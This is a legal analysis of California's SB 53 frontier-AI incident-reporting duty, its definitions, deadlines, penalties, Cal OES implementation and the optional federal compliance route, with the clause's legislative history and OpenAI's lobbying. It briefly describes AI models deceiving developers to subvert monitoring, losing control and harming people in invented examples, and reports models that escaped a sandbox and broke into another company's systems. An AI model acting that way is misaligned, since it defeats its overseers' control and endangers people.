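# Federal Standards as a Substitute for State AI Incident Reporting under California's SB 53

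## What must AI developers report to California, and what does the state do with the reports?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill the year before, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Newsom vetoed that bill, as Pho recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. The largest developers must publish, and follow, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns about serious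 dangers. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code requires developers to report certain dangerous events to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. Developers can also meet this duty by following a federal reporting standard, if Cal OES has designated one.

### Who has to report

The reporting duty depends on how much computation went into training the model. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning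 or other material modification.

A frontier developer is a person, including a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A developer partway through a training run is covered if it intends to use enough computing power for the model to qualify as a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

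Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed, describes this requirement correctly. The same committee's later briefing for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the law as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the statute, that threshold affects other duties and penalties, but not the duty to report incidents.

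### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", not every fault or misuse. Two of the four kinds of incident are defined in terms of "catastrophic risk", which the law also defines.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to mass harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses or damage of over $1 billion. It must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

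- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

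With that term in place, the four kinds of critical safety incident are:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine the model's output);
2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
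4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

Incidents involving model weights or loss of control are reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury, though one injured person is enough. A catastrophic risk that materialises can qualify through property damage alone, but the threshold is $1 billion. Only incidents in which a model deceives its developer require no actual harm. On this wording, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt.

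This narrowness is partly the result of a late change. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents with an amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, under which the theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not add to what the company must report.

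### Deadlines and the reporting form

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

The 24-hour notice need not go to Cal OES. The statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule but leaves unclear whether an early call to the police, for example, replaces the later report. The developer must probably submit both, because the 15-day duty covers "any critical safety incident" and the authority that takes the emergency call may have no other role under the act.

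Cal OES must provide a mechanism for these reports, and the report must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company.

A report must contain at least these items. They do not include the cause of the incident, the number of people harmed or the steps the developer has taken since, though a developer could put any of these in its description. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one but does not have to. The statute also encourages, but does not require, reports about foundation models below the frontier threshold.

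Suppose a developer with $80 million in annual revenue has trained one frontier model. On 3 March its engineers discover that they lost control of the model a month earlier, and that the model then disrupted hospital equipment and injured a patient. The developer has until 18 March to report to Cal OES, because the 15-day period runs from discovery. If the engineers find that the model is still active and other patients are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

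Members of the public can use the same mechanism to report an incident. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. Cal OES must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

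### What happens to a report

The statute does not specify what Cal OES's review must involve. The agency's main power after reading a report is to pass it on, and section 22757.13 does not authorize it to order a developer to correct a problem or withdraw a model.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The news outlet CalMatters (2025) noted that the copies sent to legislators and the Governor may omit information that companies describe as a trade secret. Its article also said that the state "will" share reports with them, although the statute permits this without requiring it.

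The public cannot obtain incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk or reports from whistleblowers, because all three are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that gives people access to government documents. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out, telling Cal OES about an incident is different from telling the public. The Legislature's stated reason for the exemption is that publishing these documents could put public safety at risk or make it harder to respond to an incident.

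The exception is an annual report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor beginning on 1 January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since the last report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit it from disclosing. The early reports may contain little more than totals, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of a single incident could easily identify the company.

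### Who can be fined

Section 22757.15 sets the penalties, and it applies only to large frontier developers. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a document that the act requires, or the document does not comply;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires;
- fails to comply with its own published safety framework.

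The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share.

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has the same duty to report but faces no fine under this section. The developer in the hospital example could ignore the 15-day deadline without penalty under SB 53. The law firm O'Melveny also describes the civil penalties as applying to large frontier developers.

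Other laws might fill part of the gap. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the state's Unfair Competition Law makes a violation of another law "independently actionable", meaning it can be the basis of a separate lawsuit. Failing to report under SB 53 violates state law, so the Attorney General could try suing a smaller developer under the Unfair Competition Law. The developer could reasonably reply that the Legislature chose to reserve SB 53's penalties for large companies and that a court should respect that choice. SB 53's whistleblower provisions add some pressure, because they protect safety staff at any frontier developer who tell the Attorney General that the company has violated the act.

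### Cal OES's first year

Cal OES gave the work to its California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which coordinates the state's response to cyber threats. Cal-CSIC runs an online portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. The portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists the two types of submission, quotes the provision on quarterly summaries and refers readers to the bill. It does not explain how developers should judge whether an event meets the definition, for example what would demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

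The fullest public account of the office's progress is testimony by Jonathan Snow, the deputy director whose division includes Cal-CSIC, at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed incidents of their own. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow told legislators that Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations after these incidents and had scheduled further meetings. More than seven months after the law took effect, Cal-CSIC was still establishing standard operating procedures for responding to reports.

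There is some evidence of recruitment at Cal OES. Michael Chen, who now works there, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

No count of incident reports is public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any. Snow gave no number, but said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold for a report. Snow had earlier told the committee that what the state knew about these incidents came from the companies' voluntary disclosures. Pho reported that Bauer-Kahan also said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone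 is actually complying with SB 53".

If the portal were empty, outsiders could not tell whether no qualifying incident had occurred or a developer had failed to report one. The first annual report may give a total. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, gives the due date as 1 January 2027 and lists no filings so far.

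The Attorney General has meanwhile investigated OpenAI separately. Duball reported on 2 October 2026, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose.

The reporting rules may also change. Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if they needed to change. In November, Newsom's office released recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency had written in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), includes proposals to expand safety incident reporting and to let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model.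 Neither proposal is law, and the Legislature would have to amend the act to widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

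## How does the federal compliance route work, step by step?

Subdivisions (h), (i) and (j) of section 22757.13 let a frontier developer meet its state reporting duty by following a federal standard. First, Cal OES must adopt a regulation naming a federal document as acceptable (a "designation"). The developer must then tell Cal OES that it will follow that document (a "declaration of intent"). As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Cal OES has designated any document, so developers must still report to the state in the ordinary way.

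### Cal OES designates a federal standard

Under subdivision (h), as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, Cal OES "may adopt regulations" designating one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. A guidance document is an agency's published standards or advice, which is not legally binding on its own.

The act says Cal OES "may" designate federal rules as a substitute for state reporting, so the decision is up to Cal OES. The act sets no deadline for a designation and gives developers no right to one. Until Cal OES makes a designation, a developer that reports an incident to a federal agency must also report it to California, even if the federal rules are stricter.

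A federal document must meet two conditions before Cal OES can designate it:

- its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," those in section 22757.13, a test that the act does not define further;
- it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

Both conditions must hold, because subdivision (h) refers to documents that "meet all of the following conditions". Some legal summaries get this wrong. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) joined the conditions with "or" in a summary written just after the act was signed. On that reading, Cal OES could designate federal advice on testing models for dangerous biological knowledge that did not mention incident reports, or a strict reporting rule unrelated to catastrophic risk. The statute permits neither. The firm's later client alert, *States Build Regulatory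 Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), mentions only the equivalence condition.

The wording also suggests that each document must qualify by itself. If one federal law covered incidents that injure people and another covered models that deceive their developers, Cal OES probably could not treat the two together as equivalent.

Subdivision (h) explicitly says that a federal standard need not require any reports to California, so a rule under which every report goes to a federal agency can still qualify. An online explainer, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, concludes that a developer following a designated standard does not have to report to Cal OES.

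### The developer declares its intent

The federal route is opt-in, even after designation. Under subdivision (i), a developer that wants to use it "shall declare its intent to do so" to Cal OES. Any frontier developer can do this, whatever its revenue.

The act does not prescribe a form for the declaration, require Cal OES to approve it, or require the developer to make it before an incident happens. A developer might discover an incident on 3 March, declare on 10 March and then argue that the federal deadline applies instead of the state deadline of 18 March. Under the act, the declaration has effect only "after" the developer makes it, but the state deadline would not yet have passed on 10 March, so the argument could succeed. Cal OES could try to prevent this in the designating regulation, for example by limiting each declaration to incidents discovered after it is made.

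The public could probably find out which developers have made declarations of intent. The act's exemption from the California Public Records Act does not mention them, so Cal OES would need some other ground to withhold one.

### What changes after the declaration

A declaration has two effects. The developer is "deemed in compliance" with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the designated federal standard, and failing to meet that standard is itself a violation of SB 53.

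Because of the second effect, a developer can break California law by doing something the ordinary state procedure would have allowed. Suppose the designated standard requires an initial notice within 72 hours and a full technical report within 30 days. A developer that sends the notice but not the technical report violates SB 53, although the state's own rules require only one short report. Also sending a timely report to Cal OES would not cure the violation, because the developer would still have failed to meet the federal standard.

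A company can normally disregard a federal guidance document without breaking the law. But once Cal OES has designated the document and the company has declared that it will follow it, failing to meet the document's standards violates state law.

The phrase "to the extent that" is harder to apply if the federal standard leaves out something that California requires. Suppose the designated standard covers deaths and injuries but not a model's deception of its developer. A developer finds such deception and reports it to nobody. There are two ways to read the law:

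- The developer has met every requirement of the federal standard, so California must treat it as having complied with the whole of section 22757.13.
- The developer has met the federal standard only for the incidents that the standard covers, so the state duty still applies to the deception.

The wording favours the developer, which is protected to the extent that "the frontier developer meets" the standard, and here it has met all of it. This reading also fits the design of the clause, in which Cal OES compares the federal and state rules before designation so that developers do not have to run two reporting systems. But section 5 of SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which include timely reporting to government, so a court could rule either way. It would be safer for Cal OES to refuse to designate a standard with such a gap, or to state in the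 regulation how developers must report incidents that the standard does not cover.

### Leaving the federal route

A developer can withdraw from the federal route by declaring to Cal OES that it revokes its intent to use it. The act doesn't require a reason or a notice period. From then on, the developer must report to Cal OES under the ordinary rules. Nothing in the act suggests that withdrawing erases an earlier violation.

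The route also closes if Cal OES revokes the designation. Here the agency has no choice. Under subdivision (j) it "shall revoke" the regulation if the conditions in subdivision (h) are no longer met. This could happen in at least three ways:

- a federal agency weakens or repeals the designated standard;
- the federal government changes the standard's purpose, so that it no longer concerns catastrophic risk;
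- California strengthens its own reporting rules, and the federal standard is no longer equivalent.

The last of these is a real possibility. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It specified that the new definition should cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. The recommendations that the Governor released in November propose expanding incident reporting. If the Legislature agreed, any federal standard that Cal OES had already designated would have to match the wider definition.

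The duty to revoke has no deadline, and the act does not require Cal OES to check designated standards at set intervals. Developers remain deemed compliant until Cal OES revokes the regulation, even if the federal standard already falls short. If Cal OES did nothing, someone who wanted the regulation revoked could petition the agency under the state's general rulemaking law or ask a court to order it to perform its mandatory duty, but either would take time.

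### Which duties the route covers

Deemed compliance applies to "this section", meaning section 22757.13. Most of SB 53's duties are in other sections, and a developer on the federal route must still perform them.

| Duty | Where it appears | Can a designated federal standard replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days | Section 22757.13(c)(1) | Yes |
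| Alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Section 22757.13(c)(2) | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework (large frontier developers) | Section 22757.12(a) | No |
| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | Section 22757.12(c) | No |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments on internal use (large frontier developers) | Section 22757.12(d) | No |
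| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Section 22757.12(e) | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Labor Code section 1107.1 | No |

Morrison Foerster's 2026 alert describes this scope correctly and notes that a comparable clause in Illinois also covers safety frameworks and audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* is less precise because it links possible federal standards to the act's "transparency obligations", which could lead readers to think a federal standard might replace the published reports.

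A large frontier developer that reported all its incidents to the federal government would still have to send Cal OES its summaries of internal-use risk. Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to set up a confidential channel for receiving these summaries, but the developer's duty to send them is in section 22757.12, so the federal route does not affect it.

The 24-hour duty is part of section 22757.13, so deemed compliance covers it. If Cal OES designated a standard with a single 72-hour deadline, a developer could argue that it no longer had to warn anyone within 24 hours, even when lives were at risk. Cal OES would therefore have to consider emergency warnings when deciding whether a standard is equivalent. Other laws that require an emergency warning would continue to apply, because section 5 of SB 53 makes the act's duties cumulative with duties under other law.

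A large frontier developer should also check its safety framework before it declares. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company has committed in the framework to report to Cal OES within 15 days, that commitment still applies under the federal route, and failing to comply with the framework is a separate ground for a penalty. To remove the commitment, the company would have to amend the framework and, if the change is material, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

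### Conflicts with federal contracts

Federal contracts can also displace state duties under SB 53. Under section 5(d) of the enacted bill, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. This clause is not part of section 22757.13 and works quite differently from the federal compliance route.

The contract clause can affect any duty in the act, including the safety framework and the whistleblower protections. It applies without a decision by Cal OES or a declaration by the developer. The contract need not contain any reporting standards, so the state duty can stop applying with nothing to replace it.

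The state reporting duty does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a defence agency under a contract that forbids it to disclose any malfunction to people without a security clearance, and the model malfunctions and injures someone. If the developer cannot report the incident to Cal OES without breaching the contract, the state duty does not apply to that extent. But if the contract only requires the developer to tell the agency first, there is probably no strict conflict, because the developer can do so and still report to California within 15 days. The developer would also still have to report incidents that the contract does not cover.

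Under section 5(e), the act also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or overrides, it. Preemption does not require California's agreement, whereas under the federal compliance route the state decides which federal standards to accept.

### What a designation would take

Subdivision (h) requires Cal OES to make a designation by regulation, so it cannot simply announce on its website that it accepts federal reports. California agencies must follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act when they adopt a regulation. BillTrack50's *California State Regulatory Processes* explains that the act's definition of a regulation includes any "standard of general application" that an agency adopts to implement or interpret a law it administers. A general statement that reports under a certain federal rule will satisfy SB 53 fits that definition.

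The ordinary procedure has five main stages:

1. Cal OES publishes a notice, the proposed text and its reasons. The notice appears in the California Regulatory Notice Register, a weekly state publication.
2. The public has at least 45 days to comment and can request a hearing.
3. If Cal OES makes substantial changes that are still related to the original proposal, it must allow at least another 15 days for comment.
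4. Cal OES responds to the comments and sends the complete file to the Office of Administrative Law, the state body that reviews regulations. That office has 30 working days to check, among other things, that the agency has legal authority, that the text is clear and that the regulation is consistent with the statute.
5. If the office approves the regulation, it files it with the Secretary of State, and the regulation takes effect on a date set by law or approved at the agency's request.

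To designate a federal document, Cal OES would have to explain in the rulemaking file why the document meets both conditions in subdivision (h). The Office of Administrative Law could return a regulation that plainly conflicted with the statute, but it reviews legality and would not redo Cal OES's policy judgement about how the federal and state reporting rules compare. After adoption, any interested person could ask a court to decide whether the regulation was valid.

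Cal OES has experience with this procedure. Its *Notice Rulemaking Packet* on hazardous materials rules gives reasons for the proposed changes, section by section. One change removes a sentence that Cal OES considered unnecessary and that regulated petroleum facilities had complained was vague.

A recent climate regulation shows how long the later stages can take. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) approved reporting rules for company emissions at a hearing on 26 February 2026. According to a CARB notice (2026), the board sent the rules for legal review on 20 May, withdrew them, and opened a revised text for comment from 27 July to 11 August. The Office of Administrative Law's *Recent Actions* lists the resubmitted rules under a file number dated 21 September. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that they took effect on 12 October, seven and a half months after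 the hearing, which itself followed drafting and a first comment period. A designation might be much shorter, since it could do little more than name a federal document, but a dispute over whether the document was equivalent could easily cause similar delays.

An agency can use a faster emergency procedure when it must act immediately to avoid serious harm. Cal OES would find it hard to justify using this procedure for a designation, because developers can keep reporting to the state. It could more easily justify an emergency revocation if a federal agency suddenly stopped collecting reports.

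#### Would later federal amendments count?

A California regulation can adopt the contents of another document by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Office of Administrative Law rules normally require the regulation to identify the document by title and date. An agency can leave out the date if a statute or other applicable law requires it to adopt later amendments to the document, but SB 53 does not require this.

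If those rules apply to a designation, the designation would cover the federal standard as it stood on a particular date. Later amendments would not count until Cal OES updated the regulation. For example, if the designated version set a 72-hour deadline and the federal agency later extended it to ten days, a developer that reported on day eight would have complied with current federal law but violated SB 53.

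There is a reasonable argument that a designation includes later amendments to the federal law. Cal OES would be designating a law for developers to follow, which is arguably different from copying its text into state regulations. Subdivision (j) also seems designed for standards that change. If every designation were fixed to a dated text, it would never include a weaker federal amendment, and Cal OES would have less need for a duty to revoke. But if designations included later amendments, a federal agency could change what counts as compliance in California, at least until Cal OES responded.

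SB 53 does not settle whether a designation covers later amendments to the federal standard. A well-drafted designating regulation would identify the version of the standard by date and explain what developers should do if the federal government amends it. Fixing the date would be more cautious because Cal OES would then review each amendment before developers could rely on it.

### Has Cal OES designated a standard?

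Cal OES has apparently not issued a regulation designating a federal standard. It has no entries on any subject in two lists published by the Office of Administrative Law, the list of recent actions and *Proposed Regulations Under Review*. Entries in the first have filing dates from 28 August to 12 November 2026, and the second includes files submitted up to 15 October.

These lists do not cover regulations completed earlier in 2026, and they would not include a proposal still open for public comment, because the agency would not yet have submitted it for review. But other evidence also suggests that no federal standard has been designated. The public page for the reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not mention a designated standard or tell developers how to declare their intent. Morrison Foerster's alert of 1 September describes designation as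 a future step for state agencies. The Governor's September order does not direct Cal OES to designate anything.

The federal side was also unsettled. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October a White House task force put a defence official in charge of designing a process for AI developers to report incidents to federal officials.

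The state's annual rulemaking calendar could give early notice of a designation. According to the Office of Administrative Law's *Rulemaking Calendar*, agencies must submit their planned regulations for the coming year, and Public.Law's *Government Code section 11017.6* sets a deadline of 30 January. An agency can still adopt an unlisted regulation if circumstances require it.

### Example: a missed federal deadline

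The following example is invented. A federal regulation requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours of discovery, and Cal OES has designated that regulation. A frontier developer has $2 billion in annual revenue, which makes it a large frontier developer, so the act's civil penalties can apply to it.

- **1 July 2028:** the designation takes effect.
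- **10 July:** the developer declares its intent to follow the federal regulation.
- **5 September, 9 a.m.:** its engineers discover that they had lost control of a frontier model, which then operated warehouse machinery and broke a worker's arm. They have already shut the model down, and nobody else is in danger.
- **8 September, 9 a.m.:** the 72-hour federal deadline passes. The developer has not reported.
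- **12 September:** the developer sends the federal agency a full report.
- **20 September:** the 15-day state deadline passes. The developer has sent nothing to Cal OES.

The loss of control caused bodily injury, so this is a critical safety incident. The 24-hour duty does not apply because there was no imminent risk when the engineers discovered it.

The developer breached the federal regulation by reporting four days late. Under subdivision (i), that failure also violates SB 53. The developer may also have breached the state's 15-day duty, but this is less clear. It never reported to Cal OES, and it cannot claim complete deemed compliance because it did not fully meet the federal standard. The Attorney General could argue that the ordinary state duty therefore applied and that the developer ignored it. The developer would reply that it gave the federal agency a full report within seven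 days, well within California's time limit, and that its only fault was missing the earlier federal deadline.

Withdrawing from the federal route would have only partly helped the developer. If it had revoked its declaration on 9 September and reported to Cal OES by 20 September, it would have met the 15-day reporting deadline. But it would still have missed the federal deadline on 8 September, when its declaration was in force.

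#### Who can act

The federal agency can use any enforcement powers the federal regulation gives it. In California, enforcement is up to the Attorney General. Cal OES may not know about the incident, because the developer's report went elsewhere. The injured worker cannot sue to enforce the reporting duty because, as Steptoe notes, the act gives a private right of action only to whistleblowers. The worker could still bring an ordinary injury claim, since SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law.

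An employee who manages the risk of such incidents could report the missed deadline to the Attorney General. The whistleblower protections would apply because subdivision (i) makes failing to meet the federal standard a violation of the act.

#### Does the penalty reach this breach?

Subdivision (i) makes failure to meet the federal standard a violation of "this chapter", but the penalty section, 22757.15, does not clearly cover that failure. It penalises only the failures it lists, and the closest is failing "to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13".

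The Attorney General has a good argument that these words are enough. The federal compliance route is part of section 22757.13, so once a developer chooses it, the section requires a report that meets the federal standard. It would also be odd for the Legislature to declare something a violation and then provide no penalty for it.

The developer can answer that it did report the incident, and that reporting late to a federal agency is not on the list of violations that carry a penalty. Courts often read penalty provisions narrowly, although SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally weakens that argument. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the developer had reported to nobody, because it would then have failed to report under both sets of rules. The case would be weakest if the developer had reported on time but broken another part of the federal standard, such as a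 duty to preserve technical records. That would violate SB 53, but is hard to describe as a failure to report an incident.

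## Who asked for a federal route, and how much did they get?

The federal compliance route was added to SB 53 no later than 5 September 2025, and probably on that day, eight days before the Legislature's final vote. On 11 August, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to have California treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. The enacted clause is much narrower. It covers only incident reporting and accepts only federal standards, and a developer must follow the standard as well as sign up to it.

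### The bill in July

Under the July version of SB 53, developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, summarises that version in more than 30 numbered points, none of which would have let a developer follow federal rules instead of reporting to the state. The amendments the committee proposed at the hearing, such as a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats, did not add a federal route either.

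Federal rules had a small role. The Attorney General could redefine which companies the bill covered, but had to consider similar thresholds in federal law, guidance and regulations when doing so.

By 5 September the reporting rules had changed considerably:

| | Version of 8 July | Version of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
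| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to bring it out | Reportable only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Role of federal rules | One factor in deciding which developers the bill covers | Cal OES may accept them in place of state reporting |

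The narrower definitions also make it easier for a federal standard to qualify, because Cal OES must compare it with the state's own reporting rules. A federal rule that does not cover thefts of model weights in which nobody was hurt would have fallen short under the July version, but it might qualify under the enacted one.

### When the clause appeared

The Assembly amended the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The 2 September version still sent reports to the Attorney General. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly floor analysis of that version, mentions no role for Cal OES and no federal route. The official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the next amendments replaced the Attorney General with Cal OES.

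The federal route appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the 5 September version. The clause was most likely introduced on that date, because it gives its power to Cal OES, which had no reporting role until then. The July or 2 September amendments may have given a similar power to the Attorney General. The floor analysis might not have mentioned it, since the California Legislature's updated *SB 53* (2025) also omits the federal route, even though it covers the 5 September version.

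Legislators had little time to examine the clause. The Assembly committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print late the previous week. The committee approved the bill on 11 September, the Assembly passed it on 12 September and the Senate gave final approval on 13 September. The Senate Rules Committee's summary for senators, *SB 53* (2025), does not mention the federal route and quotes a letter from the bill's sponsors that still describes developers reporting to the Attorney General.

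The committee's brief explanation of the clause differs from the statute in two ways. It describes the test for a federal standard as "equivalent or stricter", omitting "substantially". It also describes the federal standard as complying with "this bill", although the clause replaces only the duties in section 22757.13. Someone arguing for a strict test could cite the omission as evidence of what legislators understood, but the enacted wording would carry more weight.

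The committee saw a possible national benefit. It wrote that the clause "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting".

### What OpenAI requested

Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, set out OpenAI's request to Newsom. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, did not mention SB 53 by name. He asked California to consider frontier developers compliant with "its state requirements" if they did either of two things:

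- entered into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant federal agency;
- signed a parallel regulatory framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps developers of general-purpose AI models show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the federal option, Lehane pointed to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which makes agreements with developers to test their models.

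Lehane mainly argued that state rules should not duplicate or contradict national and international ones. He also argued that federal bodies could run safety tests that a state could not, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He said California should therefore encourage developers to work with those bodies. He added that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them.

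The argument about expertise is strongest for testing, because a state emergency office is poorly equipped to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The office needs much less expertise to receive a report that a model has injured someone. A company that agrees to have its models tested may also still fail to report incidents.

OpenAI would have benefited quickly from its own proposal. It had announced the previous week that it intended to sign the EU code, and it had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations. A day after the letter, OpenAI (2025) published a summary saying it had signed the code. If California had accepted the proposal as written, the company could have argued that it already complied with the state's requirements.

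### The request and the enacted clause

| | OpenAI's request | Enacted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which duties it covers | State requirements for frontier developers in general | Incident reporting under section 22757.13 |
| Which instruments count | Safety agreements with federal agencies, and parallel frameworks such as the EU code | Federal laws, regulations and guidance documents that meet the statutory conditions |
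| What the developer must do | Sign | Declare its intent and then meet the standard |
| Who decides | Not specified; compliance would follow from signing | Cal OES, by regulation |

On a plain reading, the request would have exempted a developer with a CAISI agreement from publishing a safety framework and a report on each new model. The enacted clause still requires the developer to publish both.

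The EU code cannot qualify as a substitute because it is not federal. SB 53 addresses international standards elsewhere, by requiring a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating them. A CAISI agreement with a single company is not a law or regulation, and it would be hard to call it a guidance document.

Signatories take on commitments, but OpenAI's letter did not make state compliance depend on keeping them. If a company signed the EU code and then ignored it, California would have needed another rule to withdraw its recognition. Under the enacted clause, failing to meet the designated standard violates state law.

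The request would have made compliance in California depend on agreements the state had not negotiated and might not have seen. The Legislature instead required Cal OES to judge each federal standard.

Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could more easily bear. The bill instead broadened its incident reporting requirement between the 2 September and 5 September versions, from developers with more than $500 million in revenue to every frontier developer.

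### Did the letter lead to the clause?

The clause appeared in the bill within four weeks of the letter, so the two may be connected. The clause and the letter's proposal would also both let a developer satisfy a state duty by following rules made elsewhere. Newsom, who received the letter, had some influence over the bill. In the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

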